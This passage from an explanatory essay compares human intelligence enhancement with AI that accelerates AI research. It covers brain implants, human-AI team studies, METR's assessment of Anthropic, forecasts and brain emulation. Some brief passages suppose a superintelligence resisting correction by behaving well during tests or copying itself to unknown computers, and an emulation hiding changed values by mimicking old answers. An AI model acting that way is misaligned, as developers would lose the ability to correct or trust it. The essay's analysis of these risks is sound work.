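| Synchron Stentrode, first generation | in a vein next to the brain | 16 | 10 |
| Paradromics Connexus | in the brain | hundreds | first long-term user in June 2026 |

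Neuralink is the furthest along. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study companies use to seek approval for sale. Silverman noted in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the device remains experimental and that the company had not announced how many people would take part.

Synchron's surgeons push a mesh tube of electrodes through the jugular vein into a vein near the part of the brain that controls movement, without opening the skull. The company planned to start a pivotal trial in 2026, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). In November it instead paused enrollment in a trial of its second-generation device because of a problem with the wire that connects the electrodes to the electronics, according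 to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). Synchron said it had found no safety problem and that the FDA had not requested the pause. The surgery is gentler than opening the skull, but the electrodes have to pick up signals through the wall of the vein and can only go where there is a suitable vein.

Paradromics announced in September 2026 that the first long-term user of its brain implant, a woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease, had used it to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. Her first freely chosen sentence was "Okay, I have a lot to say." Beyond medicine, the company describes its long-term aim as using brain implants to "extend human intelligence through AI and advanced computing."

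Healthy people would need much better safety evidence before accepting brain surgery to enhance their cognition. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) found that studies were small, sometimes included the same patients, and followed them incompletely. Tu concluded that doctors should not treat any current design as generally safe.

### Why restored speech is not better reasoning

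The woman with the Paradromics implant already knew what she wanted to say. Her implant bypassed the damaged path from her brain to her mouth, and it would have worked equally well whether her ideas were good or bad. To improve the ideas, an implant would have to take part in forming them.

Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, has argued that people need a faster connection to computers to keep up with AI. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, gave a reason to doubt this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They estimated that people act on their thoughts at only about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in video games and in solving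 Rubik's cubes. The senses take in far more, around a billion bits a second.

If people produce decisions at 10 bits a second, an implant that can carry more data out of the brain would do little to speed up their output. Neuralink's results are consistent with this. In 2024 the company reported that its first patient had reached 8 bits a second in a test of cursor control, while its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Even a perfect implant would only bring a patient to roughly the engineers' speed.

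The 10-bit limit applies to behavior, though, and far more information moves around inside the brain. Tsvi has proposed using implants to add connections between brain regions, which would carry signals that never become words or deliberate movements. He notes that the long insulated fibers connecting distant regions take up about half the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. These fibers also use a lot of energy, so they probably wouldn't have evolved to be so extensive unless fast long-distance communication mattered for thinking. Electronic links could be faster than natural fibers and take up less space.

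With this approach, nobody would need to write a program for thinking. Engineers don't know what a computer would have to send into the brain to make someone reason better. With extra links between neurons, the brain might learn to use the new signals by itself, as it does with natural connections.

Tsvi estimates that present implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million. The million figure is a guess, but even that many connections would be few compared with the roughly 200 million fibers that link the brain's two halves. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording calculated in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years. At that rate, going from Neuralink's 1,024 channels to a million would take about 70 years. Well-funded companies may move faster, but electrodes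 tend to kill neurons where they enter, and a thousand times as many could do serious damage. Merge Labs, which received money from OpenAI in January 2026, hopes to avoid this damage by using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue.

Connecting two people's brains might need only a hundredth as many links, and Tsvi thinks this alone makes it worth trying. The pair could exchange impressions that are hard to put into words. But he doubts it would let them solve new kinds of problems, and two people can already work together by talking.

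### Editing or adding neurons

Editing genes in an adult brain would use the same genetic variants as embryo editing. The editing tools would have to reach billions of neurons, most of them behind the barrier that stops large molecules from passing from the blood into the brain. Viruses can carry the tools across, but each virus has little room for them and the immune system may attack it. Many cells would not be edited, and others would get harmful edits.

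Even perfect delivery would come too late for the variants that act while the brain is growing. Tsvi's optimistic upper limit is 2 or 3 SD (30 to 45 IQ points). That would still count as strong enhancement, but it assumes biologists can solve the delivery problem, and he sees no clear way to do so.

Surgeons could also add neurons to the brain. Biologists can grow them from stem cells, and small transplants are in trials for Parkinson's disease. Tsvi suggests transplanting more than 100 million. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so 100 million would add less than 1 percent.

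The new cells would also have to connect to the right places. Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford reported in 2022 that clumps of human neurons transplanted into newborn rats had joined the rats' brain circuits and could influence their behavior. The team chose newborns because the rats' brains were still forming connections. In an adult, new neurons have to fit into a network that already works, and badly connected neurons can do more harm than a shortage of them.

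### Teams of people and machines

AI tools need no surgery, and they count as cognitive enhancement under Bostrom and Roache's broad definition. Their measured effects are much larger than those of drugs. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 management consultants and gave some of them GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, those who used it worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 percent higher. On a task the researchers chose because the model was bad at it, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

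These comparisons show that a person with AI can do better than a person without it. They don't show whether the AI alone would have done better still. Chess has the longest record on that question. In 1998, five years after Vinge proposed tournaments for mixed teams, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. The computers caught both players' tactical mistakes, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

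In 2005 an online chess tournament let people and computers team up however they liked. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, finishing ahead of grandmasters with powerful machines. The amateurs were unusually good at getting the programs to examine the right positions and at deciding what to do when the programs recommended different moves. Kasparov concluded that working well with computers could matter more than either chess skill or computing power.

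This advantage faded as chess programs improved, until even the best players had almost nothing to add. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow computer help, nearly all top-level games now end in draws because both sides get almost perfect advice. Vinge was right that mixed teams would be stronger than either people or machines alone, but only for perhaps 10 or 20 years.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

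Two of the experiments make the reason clearer. In one, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In the other, people spotted fake hotel reviews only 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. People who know birds can tell when the AI has made a mistake, but people who can barely recognize a fake review have no good way to decide when to overrule the AI, so they sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

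The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a lot since then. AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, so adding a person will more often make the results worse. There is some hope for creative work, where teams in the meta-analysis did relatively well, but few of the experiments covered it.

### Losing skills to the machine

An enhancement that weakens the abilities it supports could leave people worse off whenever they have to work without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and in 22.4 percent during the roughly three months after it. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors'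 workload might explain part of the drop.

Randomized experiments with learners avoid this weakness. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on mathematics practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on an exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more, without significantly hurting exam results.

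Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic found something similar among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library new to them. Those who could use AI scored 50 percent on a quiz about the library afterward, compared with 67 percent for those who could not. The AI users also did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Those who asked the AI for explanations generally learned more than those who only had it write the code.

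These studies cover months at most, and some lost skills won't matter. Few people regret that calculators have made them worse at long division. The loss matters most when people need the skill to check the machine. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to supervise an AI that programs.

### From enhanced person to supervisor

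Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a tool can be part of someone's mind. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember. They argued that his notebook does for him what memory does for other people, because he always carries it, consults it easily and trusts what he reads in it. A constantly available AI assistant could meet the same conditions.

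But Otto's notebook stores only what he chose to write, and he does all the reasoning himself. An AI can choose the method, carry it out and judge the result. The person may still set the goal, but a manager also sets goals for a team of engineers, and nobody would say the team has made the manager a better engineer.

A practical way to tell whether an AI is enhancing a person's thinking or replacing it is to remove the person and see how much worse the results get. If the AI fails without the person's ideas and corrections, it is enhancing their thinking, as the programs did for the amateur chess champions. If the work is just as good without the person, the AI is doing the thinking. The answer can change within a few years even if the person works the same way, because the AI keeps improving.

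Someone in the second position can still supervise usefully by choosing goals and stopping work that goes wrong. But the supervisor has to keep up with the AI. A program that writes 100 words a second produces nearly 3 million in an eight-hour day. A person who reads four words a second would need 25 working days to read that much, without stopping to check anything. The supervisor therefore has to read a small sample or ask another AI to check the rest. If another AI does the checking, the supervisor has to know whether it is reliable.

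## AI that speeds up AI research, and brain emulation

AI now does some AI research under human supervision. If that research makes the next AI better at research, the next round goes faster. I. J. Good called this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. By late 2026, AI was speeding up research at one AI company, though people still did the most important parts. Brain emulation could start a similar loop with a copy of a human researcher, but nobody has yet fully emulated even a worm.

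### How the loop works

1. A company builds an AI that can do part of its researchers' work, such as writing the code for an experiment.
2. With its help, the researchers sooner find better training methods or ways to get the same result from less computing power.
3. The company uses these improvements to train the next AI.
4. The new AI can do more of the research, or do it better, and the next round begins.

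Each round of improvement makes research faster, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made it his central question what returns a mind gets when it uses its thinking ability to improve that same ability. He compared the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction grows if each split causes slightly more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes slightly fewer.

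A small example shows how the outcome depends on the returns. Suppose an AI takes 12 months to find its first improvement, and every improvement doubles its research speed. The last three columns show how many months each round takes, depending on how the work needed for each improvement changes from one round to the next.

| Round | Research speed | Work falls by 20% | Work rises by 50% | Work triples |
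|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.8 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 27 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 40.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 60.8 |
| All five | | 19.8 | 36.6 | 158.3 |

Progress can keep accelerating even if each improvement takes more work than the last. If the work rises by 50 percent each time, the second improvement would take 18 months at the original speed, but the AI now works twice as fast and finishes in nine. The rounds lengthen only if the work more than doubles each time. Taken literally, the two accelerating cases would fit infinitely many rounds into 20 and 48 months, so in practice the pattern would have to end before then.

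Yudkowsky drew some of his evidence from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and evolution does not seem to have needed longer and longer to produce each gain in ability. By contrast, doubling the density of a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues.

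But spread over some 20 doublings, that is only about 15 percent more work for each doubling than for the last. Chipmakers kept up by hiring more researchers. With a fixed staff, the time between doublings would have kept shrinking only if each doubling had made the researchers more than 15 percent faster. The equivalent question for AI is how much of the research a better model speeds up.

### Computing power and waiting time

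Researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power and time however clever they are. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that a team with good AI tools can write and debug code in hours instead of days, but then has to wait for machines, electricity and clean data.

Suppose every round in the example also included a three-month training run that the AI could not shorten. In the fastest case, the rounds would take 15, 7.8, 4.9, 3.8 and 3.3 months, then level off at three. This fixed delay would prevent a runaway by limiting how fast the loop could go, but research speed would still double four times a year, a sixteenfold annual increase.

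Work that only people can do sets a similar limit. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI testing group METR, gave the example of a team that spends half its time on things other than coding. If every piece of code requires its share of that other work, even instant coding can only double the team's output. A large increase in the amount of code a company writes is therefore weak evidence of an equal increase in its research.

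### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR also produced the most detailed outside study of the loop. Its staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

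METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

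Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump with the Mythos model and no lasting change of pace, although the unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain.

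The benchmarks also have little room left to show improvement, because the best models already answer most of the questions correctly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that research-related abilities in public models are also getting harder to measure.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

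Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR listed what it could not publish, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability and safety work.

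Anthropic's public report in August was more reassuring than the private version. It described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

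The 80 percent is the weakest of METR's numbers, since it is a guess and the reasons for it are among the redactions. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's share is below half. Training compute is only part of what a lab uses, because researchers also need machines for experiments. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more machines to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

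> (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

In this model, increasing computing power by a given percentage contributes almost as much as increasing labor by the same percentage. AI would still be an indirect cause of the speed-up, since the company would have bought the extra computing power to keep up with the AI. But chips and data centers cost money and take time to build, so a speed-up that depends on them is less likely to accelerate out of control than one that depends on software alone.

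### Why doubled progress needs much faster researchers

If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

AI capability grows with better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. Finding better methods takes labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows only with the square root of labor, so labor has to become four to nine times as effective. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold.

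Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with Cotra's tenfold estimate. But Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. She compares the effect to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to each gaining a team of ten, because a team wastes time on coordination.

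Controlled experiments are a better check than self-reports, but they are still small. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of working time to make an AI training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared only two models on a single task, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But this kind of task suits AI best, because anyone can tell at once whether the script runs faster.

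### A forecast of 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its members changed their forecasts sharply after METR's study. Their main milestone is the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

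In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every author expects this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported little change in forecasts, and even the author who expected the milestone soonest had given only a 50 percent chance of reaching it before 2029.

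They changed their minds mainly because 80 percent of METR's acceleration comes to a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. In August, their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They then tried several ways of projecting the trend forward:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July to September 2027 |
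| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic itself supplies the figures on how much of its research AI performs, a measure it explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If METR's 80 percent is too high, the first and last estimates are probably too early.

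The group has also predicted both too much progress and too little. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. By November they estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They looked for the mistake in their August model but reached no firm conclusion, so the new forecast still relies partly on a model with an unknown fault.

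### Epoch's tests of real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the first round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The graders held the models to the same standards as their colleagues. The models had to find the relevant background and use the tools themselves, which most benchmarks don't require. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

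In November Epoch tested newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, but again none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An AI that does this would be a poor choice to run a research program alone, because it could not tell when its results were bad. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports early results from another Epoch test, InnovationEval, and concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

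Epoch's results are compatible with METR's, because a model that does four-fifths of a task well can save an expert most of a day even if its work needs correction. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life." So in late 2026, AI-assisted AI research still depended on people, and their judgment limited its speed. Epoch's tests give some reason to doubt that this limit will disappear in 2027, but not a strong one, because the leading score rose by 17 points in less than a month.

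### Copying a brain into a computer

Brain emulation would produce a machine mind without anyone having to design one. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom divided the task into three stages in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008):

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
2. **Reconstruct.** Software traces every neuron through the stack of images and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.
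3. **Simulate.** A computer runs equations for each neuron, connected as the neurons were in the original brain.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Four decades later, researchers have simulated parts of the worm but have not completely emulated it. A wiring diagram shows which neurons touch, but not whether one excites or suppresses another, or how strongly. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. The responses differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch.

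In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. Volunteers and scientists had spent about 33 person-years correcting errors in how software traced the neurons. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model, using very simple equations for each neuron. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts also became active, and experiments on living flies confirmed several of the model's predictions. In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected the model to a simulated fly body that could walk and groom itself, though separate software worked out the leg movements.

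In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, a piece the size of a grain of sand that contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The team had first recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched videos, so other researchers can compare the wiring with the activity. The whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger. The images of this piece took up 1,600 terabytes, and images of a human brain at the same resolution would take up about two billion terabytes.

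### The slow processes

Tsvi, who includes brain emulation in his overview of ways to enhance intelligence, thinks the main gap is in scientists' understanding of neurons, so better microscopes and more storage won't be enough. Scientists understand reasonably well what happens in a neuron in less than a second, such as how it adds up incoming signals and fires. They know much less about processes that take more than about five seconds. Over minutes and days, synapses strengthen or weaken, genes switch on and off, and chemicals change how whole regions respond.

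Thinking depends on these slow changes. An emulation with only the fast processes might recognize a face but be unable to remember seeing it, or follow a sentence without learning anything from the conversation. The fly model has this limitation because its connections never change. The same limitation would prevent an emulation from doing research, which can take months of learning about a single problem.

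The slow processes are also hard to test. An error in the equation for a neuron's firing shows up within a second, but a slightly wrong rule for learning might not cause visible problems until the emulation had run for weeks. Tsvi notes that testing the whole system would be extremely expensive, and that researchers who test the parts separately don't know exactly what each part should do. He adds that most people in the field have enough other problems that they aren't working on the slow processes.

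A commenter on his overview thought emulation looked closer than he had suggested, and cited a prediction market that gave it a 48 percent chance by 2039. Another commenter replied that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away, because people prefer to bet on questions that will pay out soon.

### Human in origin, software in use

An emulation would belong partly to both routes to superintelligence. Its memories, habits and values would come from a particular person, as with cognitive enhancement. But it would also be software, so its owner could copy it, run it faster on better hardware and read its internal states. A company with one emulated expert could run a thousand copies, and if the expert worked on emulation or AI, the copies would start the feedback loop.

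The first human emulations might think more slowly than the people they emulate. In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse cortex of about nine million neurons on Fugaku, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Each simulated second took up to 32 seconds. To reach the ten-thousandfold speed in Bostrom's example, this simulation would have to run up to 320,000 times faster, and a human cortex has well over a thousand times as many neurons.

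Partial success at brain emulation could be more dangerous than failure. Researchers might work out how the cortex learns well before they could copy a whole person, and use that knowledge to build a brain-inspired AI. Such an AI could have much of a human's ability to learn without any particular human's values. Bostrom warned in his 2014 book that work toward emulation might produce this kind of AI first. The worry carries less weight now, because engineers have since built very capable AI with little help from neuroscience. Brain research could still matter if it revealed how people learn from far fewer examples than today's models need.

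Even a complete emulation might not keep the original person's values. Tsvi points out that motivation and emotion depend heavily on structures beneath the cortex, which contain more varied kinds of cells. These structures would take more scientific work to model than the cortex, which is fairly uniform. Developers who lacked some of the details would probably adjust the emulation until it did well on what they could measure, such as memory or problem solving. An emulation could pass those tests and still care less about other people than the original person did.

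Friends and relatives could question the emulation and might notice something wrong. But an emulation with the person's memories would know how that person used to answer, and could give the same answers even if its values had changed.

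## How enhanced people and superintelligent machines differ

An enhanced person has human motives, one body and a brain that runs at roughly the usual speed, but a superintelligent machine might have none of these. The table compares a person enhanced as an embryo with an AI system of the kind companies build now, because these are the most likely forms of strong enhancement and machine superintelligence.

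| Property | Person enhanced as an embryo | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| One round of improvement | About 25 years, because nobody can judge the result until the children grow up. | Months, because developers can test a new model as soon as they have trained it. |
| Copying | Impossible, because even a clone would have to learn everything again. | Almost immediate, because a copy of the software includes everything the original learned. |
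| Running speed | Close to other people's, because the neurons work in the same way. | Possibly thousands of times faster, because circuits switch much faster than neurons fire. |
| Upper limit | Unknown but probably fairly near, because the brain has to fit in a skull and live on what a body supplies. | Unknown but probably much higher, because developers can keep adding hardware. |
| Starting motives | In or near the human range, because the genes still build a human brain. | Uncertain, because training rewards behavior and doesn't set motives directly. |
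| How well others understand it | Fairly well, because people have a lifetime of practice with human minds. | Poorly, because a system's explanation may not match how it reached an answer. |
| Correcting a mistake | Slow and incomplete, because nobody can take the genes back. | Easy at first, because developers can retrain or delete a model, but perhaps impossible once it can resist. |

### Rounds, copies and speed

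Iterated embryo selection would speed up only the laboratory work. Developers would have to wait for the children to grow up to find out whether the genetic score used to select the embryos still predicted anything. Enhanced scientists might design better methods for the next generation, but they could not make childhood much shorter. If a human generation takes 25 years, an AI company that trains a new model every six months completes 50 rounds in that time, so it could keep pace even if each round achieved only a fiftieth as much.

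Even strong supporters of enhancement don't expect enhanced people to keep pace with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare the attempt to building cyborg horses in 1908 to compete with the Model T. Engineers could in principle make a horse as fast as a racing car, but they would build the car long before that.

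Digital minds can be copied, which widens the gap between them and enhanced people. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) put the cost of raising an American child at $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, and many kinds of work require several more years of education. Another copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it. Sotala quotes Shulman and Bostrom's prediction that even a few such minds could multiply exponentially until something else limited them. For AI today, that limit would be chips and electricity.

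Copies of an AI also share its faults. If one copy overlooks a flaw in an argument, a thousand copies probably will too. A thousand enhanced people with different genes and upbringings would be more likely to include someone who noticed it.

Small differences in speed add up. Sotala points out that a mind only 10 percent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. But buying more processors doesn't always make a mind faster, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. He cites Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing:

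> speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *n*)

Here *f* is the share of the work that a program can divide among processors, and *n* is the number of processors. If 95 percent of the work is divisible, a thousand processors make the program about 20 times faster, and a million make it hardly any faster still. A machine could use the remaining hardware to follow more lines of thought at once or to run more copies of itself. Extra chips may therefore increase the amount of thinking more than the speed of any one thought.

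Brains have much less room to grow than machines do. *Biological superintelligence a solution to AI safety* suggests engineering people with larger brains and skulls. Such a brain would need more energy, its signals would have farther to travel, and a baby with one would probably have to be delivered by cesarean. An ordinary brain uses about 20 watts, while a large AI data center can use more than ten million times as much.

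### Undoing a mistake

While developers control an AI, they can correct it far more easily than anyone can correct a person. They can go back to an earlier version, or test a change on many copies and delete the ones that turn out badly. Sotala notes that some changes could still cause harm that only appears much later. These methods could also fail if a superintelligence wanted to avoid correction, because it could behave well during tests or copy itself to computers its developers don't know about.

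Enhanced people are harder to correct than today's AI, but probably much easier to correct than a superintelligence that has escaped control. Nobody can restore an earlier version of a person, and parents who regret a genetic edit can't remove it from a grown child, who may pass it on to their own children. But an enhanced criminal still has only one body, needs sleep and can go to prison.

Ordinary checks may also work less well on very clever people. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) lists ways enhancement could increase the danger from AI, though its author, Tsvi, doesn't believe all of them. Society might be worse at teaching enhanced people its values, understanding what they are doing, catching them in a lie or punishing them. The first people to use the technology might also be unusually willing to break rules, and might raise their children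 to do the same.

Gaps of 50 IQ points already exist between people, and most exceptionally clever people obey the law. But nobody has experience with a large group of people whose intelligence is far beyond today's range. They could check one another, because each could follow the others' reasoning. Tsvi worries that they might instead form a close community that shares the same mistakes, while everyone else trusts them too much to object.

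### The claim that people come "pre-aligned"

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AI doesn't, because the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else. Enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from the same website, adds that people can usually follow one another's reasoning. They want only enough enhancement to produce researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, who might then work out how to align AI. These researchers would not have to stay sane while their minds grew millions of times larger.

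The claim that enhanced people would be "pre-aligned" is better understood as a claim about the range of their possible motives. It doesn't mean they would do what their makers intended, which parents can't rely on even with ordinary children. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes the minds of biological creatures as a small corner of a much larger space of possible minds. The human part of that corner includes murderers and tyrants, but very few people who wouldn't care if everyone else died. An AI's motives could fall far outside the human range.

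The evidence that enhanced people would share ordinary human motives is strongest for small enhancements. A couple who choose the best of ten embryos get a child they could have had by chance, so there is no reason to expect the child to have alien motives. That reasoning doesn't apply to a person whose genome scores 10 standard deviations above average, or to one with an implant that changes the brain in ways no natural gene does.

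Even ordinary human motives are only partly reassuring. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024) attributes a "natural alignment" to people, who evolved to cooperate and to learn from their society. But it also points to wars, bias and favoritism toward one's own group, and recommends that AI developers copy only selected features of the brain. Enhancement doesn't offer that choice, because an enhanced person keeps their other human traits.

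People also behave well partly because they need others and fear retaliation. Someone who became far more capable than everyone else could lose that restraint even if the parts of the brain that produce sympathy and ambition stayed the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a power grab is a reasonable worry, but expect it to be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. These conditions are sensible, but the first two are hard to combine with the most powerful methods of enhancement. Those methods are used on embryos, which can't show that they are altruistic, and the methods available for adults are weak or speculative. An institution could wait for enhanced children to grow up and hire the kindest of them, but the rest would be just as clever and would work elsewhere. Tsvi assumes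 that enhancement would be open to everyone, because limiting it to good people seems to him largely unworkable and morally fraught.

Slow enhancement has a similar problem. A child receives all of a genetic enhancement at conception, so developers could go slowly only by raising the limit a little with each generation, which would take many decades. The institution is the easiest of the three conditions to meet, especially if it employs enough enhanced people to check one another's work.

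### Could a machine be kinder?

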